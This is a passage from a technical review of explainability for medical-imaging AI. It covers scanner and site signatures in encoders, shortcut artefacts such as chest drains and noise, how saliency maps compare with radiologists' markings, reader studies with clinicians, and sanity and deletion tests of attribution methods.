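How an encoder is trained can still affect how sensitive it is to the scanner. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same 20 people were scanned on eight machines. Encoders trained with information about anatomy or age gave stable results across scanners, but self-supervised encoders did not. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared which chest X-rays different models represent as similar, and found that agreement between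 models depended more on source dataset and X-ray view than on medical findings.

This does not show that a diagnosis uses the signature. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) measures separately whether the scanner can be predicted and whether the diagnosis transfers to a new scanner. Results from pathology support measuring the two separately. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a simple classifier identified the hospital from an encoder's summary of a stomach slide with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. Subtracting each hospital's average lowered this to 70.9%. A more thorough correction lowered it to below 60% but did not improve the diagnosis any further, so the information it removed was apparently irrelevant to the task.

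Chest X-rays give a similar result. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained self-supervised encoders to hide which hospital a scan came from. This made the hospital harder to predict but only sometimes improved pneumonia detection at other hospitals. Rahbar found that removing a signature did not harm a classifier with one label per scan but made segmentation worse, presumably because some of the removed information also describes anatomy.

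### Artefacts planted on purpose

It is hard to tell whether a map is right about a real artefact, because nobody knows in advance whether the model relies on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues solved this by planting artefacts themselves (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). In one experiment, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. In others, they used vertical stripes or a blurred background. The networks were convolutional and trained with labels, so the results apply to self-supervised ViTs only by analogy.

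They tested whether a network relied on an artefact by adding it to images that the network had assigned to another class. They counted the network as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to it, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for every artefact and class. They then compared the attribution maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The scores below measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation drops negative values as it works backwards through the network.

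| Attribution map, hand X-rays | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't. Guided backpropagation was the best at revealing the shortcut and also the most prone to false alarms. On photographs of dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). A bright tag on one of these maps is therefore weak evidence of reliance. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

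Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps can reveal a shortcut that nobody is looking for. To simulate this, they used X-rays without tags and compared the maps of a network that relied on tags with those of a normal one. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and someone who sees only the defective network's maps has nothing to compare them with. The test is stricter than many developers would face, since DeGrave and colleagues found suspicious markers by making maps of X-rays that contained them. A developer whose test images lack the artefact couldn't find it that way.

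People did not do much better with the maps. The researchers asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a defective classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. The median with SmoothGrad was still 3 when participants were warned about possible artefacts. It fell to 2 only among those who were warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how a class score responds to a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag.

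*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Neither side disputes that a developer is in a much better position if they suspect a particular visible artefact.

### Shortcuts that have no location

Blur was difficult to show on the maps because it is not a separate object in the image. Noise is an even clearer example. Boland and colleagues trained supervised convolutional networks to detect pneumothorax, and added faint noise to every positive X-ray in the training set. In the test set, the network found every pneumothorax in X-rays with noise and none in those without it.

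A heatmap could not reveal this shortcut, because the noise covers the whole image, including the lungs. If the network relied mainly on noise over the lungs, an accurate attribution map would highlight the lungs and reassure a radiologist, because the map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. Deletion tests have the same weakness, since covering a lung removes both the noise and the anatomy there. A better test is to add the noise to a clean X-ray, or remove it from a noisy one, and record whether the diagnosis changes.

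Boland and colleagues did find a sign of the noise inside the network by attaching small classifiers to its intermediate layers and comparing it with a network trained on clean images. With noise as the shortcut, even the earliest layers were far too confident, whereas with a small white square, overconfidence appeared mainly in the later layers. Diffuse shortcuts such as noise were also harder to remove. Their remedy trains the network to match, layer by layer, a teacher trained on a small set of clean images. It reduced the gap in detection rates between X-rays with and without the artefact from 100 percentage points to 8 for a square in a fixed place, but only to 38 for noise.

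Such shortcuts exist in real data too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If a detector can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could learn to do the same. The sharpness and contrast detectors could do this in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method examines the data rather than a trained model, so it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a model uses it.

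### Comparing three models with OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that looks for patterns across a whole test set instead of inspecting single maps. It can find cues that people cannot see. OSCAR needs three models: the diagnostic model being tested, a reference model trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and a model that predicts the attribute suspected of being a shortcut, such as the patient's sex.

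For each model, the program makes an attribution map of every test image, divides it into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all images. If the suspect model ranks regions much as the sex model does, it may be using the same cues. But the two could also agree simply because both find the middle of the chest informative. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the reference model's ranking can explain and correlates what is left. In terms of the ordinary correlations between suspect (T), sex (S) and reference (B) models, the result is

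*ρ* = (*r*ₜₛ − *r*ₜᵦ *r*ₛᵦ) / √((1 − *r*ₜᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₛᵦ²))

If the suspect and sex models correlate at 0.5 and each correlates with the reference at 0.7, *ρ* is only 0.02, and there is no sign of a shortcut. If they correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with the reference at 0.5, *ρ* is 0.73.

Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using X-rays in which nearly all the women had fluid and nearly all the men did not. Most of the networks were convolutional, and all learned the diagnosis from labels. *ρ* was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they balanced the training data. But *ρ* became strongly negative in an experiment with photographs of faces, where a shortcut linked gender to hair colour. They take this as a sign that the cues are concentrated in parts of a face but spread widely over a chest X-ray, perhaps because of shadows from breast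 tissue.

How well a network's features encoded sex was a poor guide to how much the network relied on it, so measuring the encoding would have missed all this. A simple classifier could predict sex from the biased ResNet50 network's features with an AUC of 0.924 and from the balanced network's features with an AUC of 0.909, although the balanced network was far more accurate in its worst group.

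OSCAR requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it cannot discover a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It also depends on the attribution maps being reasonably faithful and the images being roughly aligned. Using its maps to weaken suspicious regions raised worst-group accuracy on faces from 21% to 75% with ResNet50. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and with a second network it fell slightly.

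### Listing what the encoder has learned

The RAD-DINO experiment with chest drains used a different approach that does not require anyone to name the shortcut first. Fel and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the encoder's output tokens. It rewrites each token as a combination of 64 features from a dictionary of 12,288. Using so few features encourages each one to stand for something recognisable.

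They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax. A language model then described what each feature highlights and scored how likely it was to be a spurious cue rather than evidence of disease. It had no labels for drains, and one version of its instructions did not tell it to look for tubes. It still picked out features for chest drains, as well as ECG leads near the shoulders, printed text at the top border and a strip of black padding at the bottom.

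A feature in the dictionary describes the encoder, but the head might not use it. A linear head depends on the drain only through *w* · *v*, where *w* holds the head's weights and *v* is the direction in which a drain shifts the representation. Fel and colleagues trained new heads with a penalty on (*w* · *v*)², using several directions to capture drains in different positions. With directions based on the language model's choices, several of the new heads matched or exceeded the 56.0% worst-group accuracy of the head trained on balanced data. The ordinary head reached only 33.3%, so the improvement is good evidence that the ordinary head relied on these features.

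The audit depended partly on human knowledge of the drains. The language model chose the features without drain labels, but the researchers used such labels to balance the 600 X-rays from which they computed the directions, and to choose each method's settings. The drain also predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the training set, which made drain features especially likely to be among the 120. A hospital with a rarer or unsuspected artefact would have no labels for balancing the X-rays or choosing the settings, and the artefact's feature might never reach the language model.

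## Do the maps agree with doctors?

Researchers often check a salience map by measuring how well its bright areas match a box or outline that a doctor has drawn around the disease. A close match shows that the map is plausible to a doctor, but not that it is faithful to what the model relied on.

### Hits and overlap

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the expert's marking. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit. Intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, is the area two regions share divided by their combined area.

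In a scan divided into 100 equal squares, suppose the expert's box covers 60 squares and the bright part of the map covers 10, all inside the box. The map scores a hit, but its IoU is only 10/60, or 0.17. A map whose brightest point fell in a random square would also hit this box 60% of the time. If the box covered only 4 squares, a random point would hit it 4% of the time, so a hit would be much better evidence that the map had located the disease.

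Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, used both scores. To compute the IoU, they kept the brightest 5% of the map's pixels and drew the smallest box that contained them. This penalises maps of small lesions. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so if the expert's box measures 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 pixels), even a perfectly centred map can't score above 0.41. A stray bright patch in a far corner, which a high-norm token might produce, would stretch the map's box across most of the image and lower the IoU to around 0.02. The pointing game would still count a hit if the brightest point lay on the lesion.

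### Four starting points and three kinds of map

Chung and colleagues used colonoscopy images with polyps, breast MRI with tumours, endoscopy images of an inflamed oesophagus, and bone X-rays with fractures or metal implants. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 diseased images from each collection. For each collection, the researchers trained four ViTs of the same design. One started from random weights, and the other three were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, one with labels, one with DINO and one with an MAE. All four then learned the diagnosis from labelled medical images, so the results describe fine-tuned models whose self-supervised training used no medical images.

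The three kinds of map were Grad-CAM on the last attention layer, the class token's attention in that layer, and Chefer's relevance method. Each cell below gives the hit rate, then the IoU.

| Images | Starting weights | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Attention | Chefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | Random | 96.0% | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.33 |
| Polyps | Labels | 99.7% | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
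| Polyps | DINO | 99.6% | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.63 |
| Polyps | MAE | 99.6% | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| Breast MRI | Random | 74.6% | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.03 |
| Breast MRI | Labels | 78.9% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| Breast MRI | DINO | 78.5% | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Breast MRI | MAE | 79.8% | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.08 |
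| Oesophagus | Random | 69.3% | 0.88 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.34 |
| Oesophagus | Labels | 85.3% | 0.80 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| Oesophagus | DINO | 85.0% | 0.72 / 0.32 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| Oesophagus | MAE | 85.5% | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.62 |
| Bones | Random | 70.2% | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.40 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| Bones | Labels | 80.6% | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.56 |
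| Bones | DINO | 81.0% | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| Bones | MAE | 82.2% | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.39 |

On breast MRI, the DINO model's attention peaked inside the expert's box in 26 of 50 images (52%), compared with 20 (40%) for Chefer's method and 5 (10%) for Grad-CAM. The gap between the first two could easily be chance. No map of any breast MRI model had an average IoU above 0.08. The tumours may be too small for a high IoU, or the brightest pixels may be scattered, but the averages aren't enough to tell which.

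Models with nearly the same accuracy gave very different maps. The three pretrained polyp models were all between 99.6% and 99.7% accurate, but the hit rates of their attention maps were 0.36, 0.68 and 0.96. DINO's attention maps had a higher hit rate than those of the label-pretrained model on three of the four collections, but a higher IoU on only two. The MAE's maps were better than DINO's on polyps and worse on bones.

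The attention map of the least accurate model had the highest hit rate for the oesophagus, 0.98. Chung and colleagues warn that large boxes inflated the results for the oesophagus and bones. They do not report how often a random or central point would hit the boxes, so it is unclear how much of the 0.98 is due to the map. In the bone X-rays, a map that highlights a bright implant counts as correct because the label covers implants as well as fractures. A model meant to detect only fractures could produce the same map by using the implant as a shortcut.

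Attention maps had more hits than Chefer's method in ten of the sixteen rows and fewer in four. Chefer's method had the higher IoU for all twelve pretrained models. Chung and colleagues therefore suggest attention maps for finding the single most important location and Chefer's method for other purposes. Their advice is reasonable for matching experts' boxes, but they caution that comparing maps with those boxes can favour the wrong method when a model relies on spurious correlations.

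### A radiologist's ratings of slices and lesions

Müller-Franzes and colleagues had a radiologist with five years' experience rate maps from their Medical Slice Transformer and from a 3D ResNet, a convolutional network. The radiologist did not know which model had produced each map, though the two models' maps may have looked different enough to tell apart. The table shows how many maps out of 50 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and how many pointed to the lesion's core.

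| Scans | Slice transformer: slice | Slice transformer: core | 3D ResNet: slice | 3D ResNet: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 40 | 26 | 23 | 0 |
| Chest CT | 49 | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| Knee MRI | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The slice transformer did much better, but the comparison changes both the model and the mapping method. The slice transformer's maps come from multiplying attention weights, while the ResNet's come from Grad-CAM. Applying Grad-CAM to the slice transformer would have helped to separate the two effects. The ResNet distinguished malignant from benign nodules with an AUC of 0.92, although none of its maps pointed to a nodule's core. It must have used some informative part of the scan, so Grad-CAM may be responsible for at least some of the failure.

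In the knee results, agreement depends heavily on the criterion. The slice transformer's maps highlighted the right slice in 47 of 50 cases but the core of the torn cartilage in only 3. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and came from a single rater. They also compared maps from different encoders by eye and found that adding registers to DINOv2 made the maps less focused, even though registers are meant to remove stray bright spots.

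### Compared with an average patient

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared attribution maps with a baseline that uses no model. They averaged radiologists' markings from the training and validation X-rays into one mask, which shows only where the disease usually appears, and used it for every test patient.

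The study tested eight attribution methods on convolutional networks trained with labels to detect pneumothorax or pneumonia. It scored the maps by the area under the pixel-level precision-recall curve, which is high when a map highlights most of the area doctors marked and little else.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attribution methods | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
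| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, significantly outperformed the average mask on either disease. On the pneumonia X-rays, SmoothGrad and a smoothed form of integrated gradients matched the radiologists' boxes better when the network had random weights than after training. A map can therefore agree with doctors to some extent even when the network has learned nothing about the disease. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease when doctors need to know where it is.

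Radiologists' own accuracy at locating findings sets a higher standard for the maps. *MedicalPatchNet* reports hit rates for several maps alongside a radiologist benchmark on CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays in which experts outlined ten kinds of finding. With supervised convolutional networks, Grad-CAM's hit rate on this collection was on average 29% below that of radiologists, and 66% below for lung lesions. The maps were worst at locating small or irregularly shaped findings. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the network had an AUC of 0.97, but the map's brightest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

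Experts' outlines are not exact either, so a map should not need an IoU close to 1 to count as a good match. On CheXlocalize, the highest average IoU between two groups of radiologists was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

### Maps judged by eye

Many comparisons of self-supervised methods are based on a few pictures. In *Shifting to machine supervision*, Singh, Chukkapalli and colleagues (2024) trained networks on unlabelled photographs of skin lesions using either DINO or CASS. CASS trains a convolutional network and a transformer to represent the same image in similar ways. The team then fine-tuned the networks with labels and mapped the gradient of the class score. They report that most of the maps missed the diseased area, and that DINO's maps were worse than CASS's.

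They judged this by eye and did not score the maps. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, DINO had the worse-looking maps but the higher recall (the share of cases of each class that the model finds), at 0.64 against 0.60, although the margins of error overlap. *Trade-Off Analysis of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) also compares maps by eye, looking at a self-supervised encoder and supervised networks on a few brain MRI images. Chung and colleagues found both accurate and inaccurate examples for all the methods they tested, so a small selection could favour any of them.

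Larger samples can be selective too. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of a chest X-ray network an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. The network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so the score does not measure how plausible the maps look when the diagnosis is wrong. Even among these correct cases, the clinicians found 9 maps in which the network seemed to focus on artefacts.

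### What a match or a miss can mean

A match with a doctor's box is evidence about the model only if the map would probably have missed the box had the model relied on something else. Suppose a mapping method highlights the lesion in 90% of scans when the model relies on the lesion, and in 85% when the model relies on a text marker instead. If a developer considers the two equally likely, seeing the lesion highlighted should raise the probability that the model relies on it from 50% to only 51%. If the 85% were 10% instead, the probability would rise to 90%.

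The localisation studies measure something close to the first figure but not the second, because the researchers don't know what their models rely on. Adebayo and colleagues could compare the two cases because they added the artefacts themselves.

A miss is also ambiguous:

- The map may be wrong. This is the likeliest explanation for many of the misses on medical devices in CheXlocalize, since the network could hardly have recognised the devices so well without using their appearance.
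- The model may rely on a shortcut, such as a chest drain, which a faithful map would highlight.
- The marking may be too narrow. A large pneumothorax can push the heart to one side, and a model might reasonably use that sign even though it lies outside the outline.

A researcher who chooses the mapping method that agrees best with doctors could therefore reject one that accurately shows what a faulty model relies on. Whatever its cause, a low score is still a good reason not to use a map to show doctors where the disease is.

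### Whether maps improve doctors' decisions

A map could help doctors even if it matched their markings poorly, for example by showing them that a model had relied on a chest drain. Studies can test this by having doctors read scans with and without maps, but many compare the wrong conditions. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors read each X-ray alone and then with an AI heatmap. Any change in their readings could have come from learning what the AI had detected, which they could have been told without a map.

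*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by showing the model's prediction both times. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, read 160 chest X-rays with the prediction alone and then with a map as well. The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions. The model was a ViT trained with labels at every stage, and most of the maps came from Grad-CAM or from TMME, a form of gradient attention rollout.

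Subtracting the paper's totals for correctly predicted X-rays from its totals for all X-rays gives the results for the wrong predictions.

| X-ray and model prediction | Radiologists correct before the map | Radiologists correct after the map |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, model correct | 162 of 210 (77%) | 165 of 210 (79%) |
| Pneumothorax, model wrong | 49 of 120 (41%) | 51 of 120 (43%) |
| No pneumothorax, model correct | 56 of 60 (93%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
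| No pneumothorax, model wrong | 70 of 90 (78%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |

After seeing the maps, the radiologists had a net gain of 5 correct readings out of 480, which a second look at the same X-rays could explain. The maps hardly helped them overrule wrong predictions, but didn't make them more likely to accept those predictions. The radiologists did much worse when the model was wrong. Wollek and colleagues suggest that the wrong predictions biased the radiologists, though X-rays that a model gets wrong may also be harder for people to read.

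The radiologists rated the maps more favourably than the effect on their decisions would suggest. They rated TMME maps useful in 47% of cases and Grad-CAM maps in 39%. When the model was wrong, they still found TMME maps useful in 41 of 90 ratings and Grad-CAM maps in 27 of 90. It is unclear what "useful" means in these cases, since a map might expose the error or make it more convincing. After the study, participants said the maps had helped them notice the model's focus on chest tubes, which both kinds of map sometimes highlighted.

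Wollek and colleagues also included artificial maps drawn from experts' outlines of the pneumothorax. When the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, the radiologists rated these maps useful in 63% of cases, compared with 52% for TMME and 51% for Grad-CAM. The artificial maps contained no information about what the model relied on, so the radiologists were rating how well the maps located the pneumothorax, not how well they explained the model's prediction.

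Some studies report larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already read the same images without maps, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement. The maps also matched experts' outlines unusually well, with an IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91, so the result may not apply to maps as poor as those for breast MRI.

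How much an explanation helps may also depend on its form and on the doctor's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the image than with ones based on typical examples. They were also more receptive to the AI's advice, which is an advantage only if the advice is good. The paper also cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

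*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This figure alone doesn't show that the explanations did any harm, because the biased predictions could have caused the whole fall. Testing this would require comparing the same biased predictions with and without explanations.

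Studies that ask doctors for their opinions are even harder to interpret, because clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked 15 pathologists about attribution maps for Gleason grading, which rates the aggressiveness of prostate cancer from tissue slides. The model was a convolutional network trained with labels. The researchers chose ten slides, most of which the model had graded correctly. In 29 of the 44 completed questionnaires, the pathologist agreed that the maps were helpful, and in 27 that they made the AI more trustworthy. The sample contained too few errors to test whether this trust would extend to wrong grades.

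Surgeons were less satisfied in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where they gave salience maps the lowest average score of the explanations tested. One complained that the map showed where the AI was looking but not how confident it was. Others noted that it highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries instead of the nearby transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

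The Gleason study also accidentally tested whether pathologists' preferences depend on a map being correct. Each method had two overlays, one for a chosen grade and one for all grades together. Grad-CAM's second overlay was inverted by mistake, so it highlighted the regions that mattered least to the method. The pathologists still ranked Grad-CAM second of the five methods. Most of them preferred its other overlay, which was correct, and this may explain the ranking. Manz and colleagues attribute the ranking to a preference for maps that highlight broad regions.

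## Do the maps show what the model uses?

Some researchers test whether a map is faithful to the model, and not just plausible to a doctor, by scrambling the model's weights and checking whether the map changes. Others remove the regions that the map ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes.

### Scrambling the weights

If a mapping method produces nearly the same map for a trained network and for a copy with random weights, the map contains little about what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two checks on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network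 trained on the true labels.

The networks learned from labelled photographs and small labelled pictures of digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed much the same even when every layer was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. ATMask's texture map is partly an edge detector too, and would fail in the same way if someone presented it as an explanation.

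With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the signs of the pixel values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, became unrelated to those in the original map almost immediately. A map that displays only the size of the values would therefore look far more stable than one that also displays their signs.

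Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, applied the weight check to six frozen encoders, including an MAE pretrained on unlabelled photographs. A linear head on each encoder sorted photographs of cattle into healthy animals and two diseases. They added two reference correlations. The first, between maps from two halves of each encoder's 25 trained heads, was 0.95 or more, which is roughly what an unchanged model should give. The second, between maps of two different images of the same class, served as a floor.

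The researchers' main maps, which used gradients and activations near the end of each network, passed. After they scrambled the head, the correlation with the original map fell to 0.19 or less for every encoder. LeGrad, which sums a signal over layers, gave a less clear result. Scrambling the last block of the MAE changed the predicted class in 6 of 12 images, but the LeGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.957 with the originals. The other eleven blocks were intact and probably dominated the sum. The correlation fell, to 0.122, only when the researchers scrambled all the blocks.

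An attention map from a frozen encoder always fails the part of the check that scrambles the head. The head isn't used to compute the map, so the maps before and after scrambling have a correlation of exactly 1. Training the head on shuffled labels doesn't change the map either. Scrambling the encoder may change it, so the map could describe the encoder, but it cannot explain why a particular head gave a particular diagnosis.

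### What a pass proves

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A pass proves very little beyond that. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise passes with top marks. The usual similarity score contains the factor

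(2*σ*ₐᵦ + *C*) / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² + *C*)

where *σ*ₐᵦ is the covariance of the two maps, *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ᵦ² are their variances and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of independent random numbers have an expected covariance of zero, so the score is close to zero, as if the method were extremely sensitive to the model. Noisy methods such as the plain gradient benefit from the same effect.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when weights are scrambled. If an encoder does not respond to the black border of an X-ray, no head, trained or random, can respond to it, so a faithful map leaves the border dark. In a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with residual paths, even the class scores before and after scrambling a layer stayed clearly correlated. ViTs have residual paths too, so the same may apply to them. Ranking methods by how much their maps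 change is therefore a mistake. In an occlusion test, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although it does badly on weight-scrambling tests.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the images used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map may highlight it. They built pictures with two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the first. Even with guided backpropagation, this network's maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network's maps highlighted both objects. Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, so trained and random networks might both produce maps of the ribs and the edge of the heart, which would make a failed check hard to interpret.

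A method can also pass the scrambling check when the model relies on the wrong features. Valerio and Ticona shrank each cattle photograph to sixteen coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister or lump. A simple classifier trained on these blocks still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.527, compared with 0.333 for chance and 0.819 for the MAE. So a model can solve much of the task from how the photograph was taken, and the scrambling check cannot show whether the encoders did this.

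### A confidence curve, step by step

Deletion tests remove patches from the image in the order the map ranks them, and insertion tests add patches to an empty image in the same order. Both record the model's confidence as the image changes. The table shows invented results for one X-ray, using the map's order and a random order.

| Share of patches removed or restored | Deletion, map | Deletion, random | Insertion, map | Insertion, random |
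|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The area under each curve is the average confidence across the curve. To compute it, the program averages the confidence at the two ends of each step, multiplies by the step's width of 0.2 and adds up the results. For deletion in the map's order, this gives 0.2 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.26. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score, and both should beat a random order. Without that comparison, a score of 0.26 means little, because any map would get a low deletion score if the model lost confidence whenever anything was missing.

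The insertion and deletion tests can give conflicting results. The method in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) had the best insertion score of those compared on a medical dataset, but its multi-scale version did worse than most of its rivals at deletion. The paper's explanation is that deletion guided by a finely detailed map removes scattered pixels, which damages an image less than removing one solid block. According to *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird photographs, the tests also favour maps concentrated on the few pixels to which a model is most sensitive, which helps Grad-CAM in deletion.

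A related test removes many random groups of pixels and correlates each group's effect on the output with the map's average value over that group. Komorowski and colleagues used it on 300 chest X-rays with their supervised ViT. The mean correlations were low, at 0.16 for Chefer's method, 0.10 for attention rollout and 0.07 for LIME, which estimates importance by switching regions of the image on and off. The standard deviation for Chefer's method was 0.18, larger than its mean, so for many X-rays the map probably had no useful relation to the output.

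### Blacked-out patches are unlike any scan

Blacking out patches of an image may lower a model's confidence because the image now looks strange, rather than because it has lost evidence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of photographs given to a convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. When they removed the patches that an explanation ranked highest, the predictions changed about as quickly with the network's own explanations as with random ones.

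The choice of fill can also determine which method scores best. If a model computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ from two pixels with values of 0.1 and 0.9, setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the second looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to the first pixel instead changes the score by 1.5 on average, and adding it to the second changes the score by only 0.5, so the first looks more important. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. Integrated gradients and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the fill is zero, as are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when the fill is uniform noise.

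Picard and colleagues found the same instability in deep networks trained on photographs, including a ViT. Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because the score mainly favours maps that quickly make the image look normal again. The test starts from an empty image, so 80% of the score came from images very unlike the networks' training data. None of the usual fills both removed the information and kept the image realistic, and filling the gaps with a generative model did not solve the problem either.

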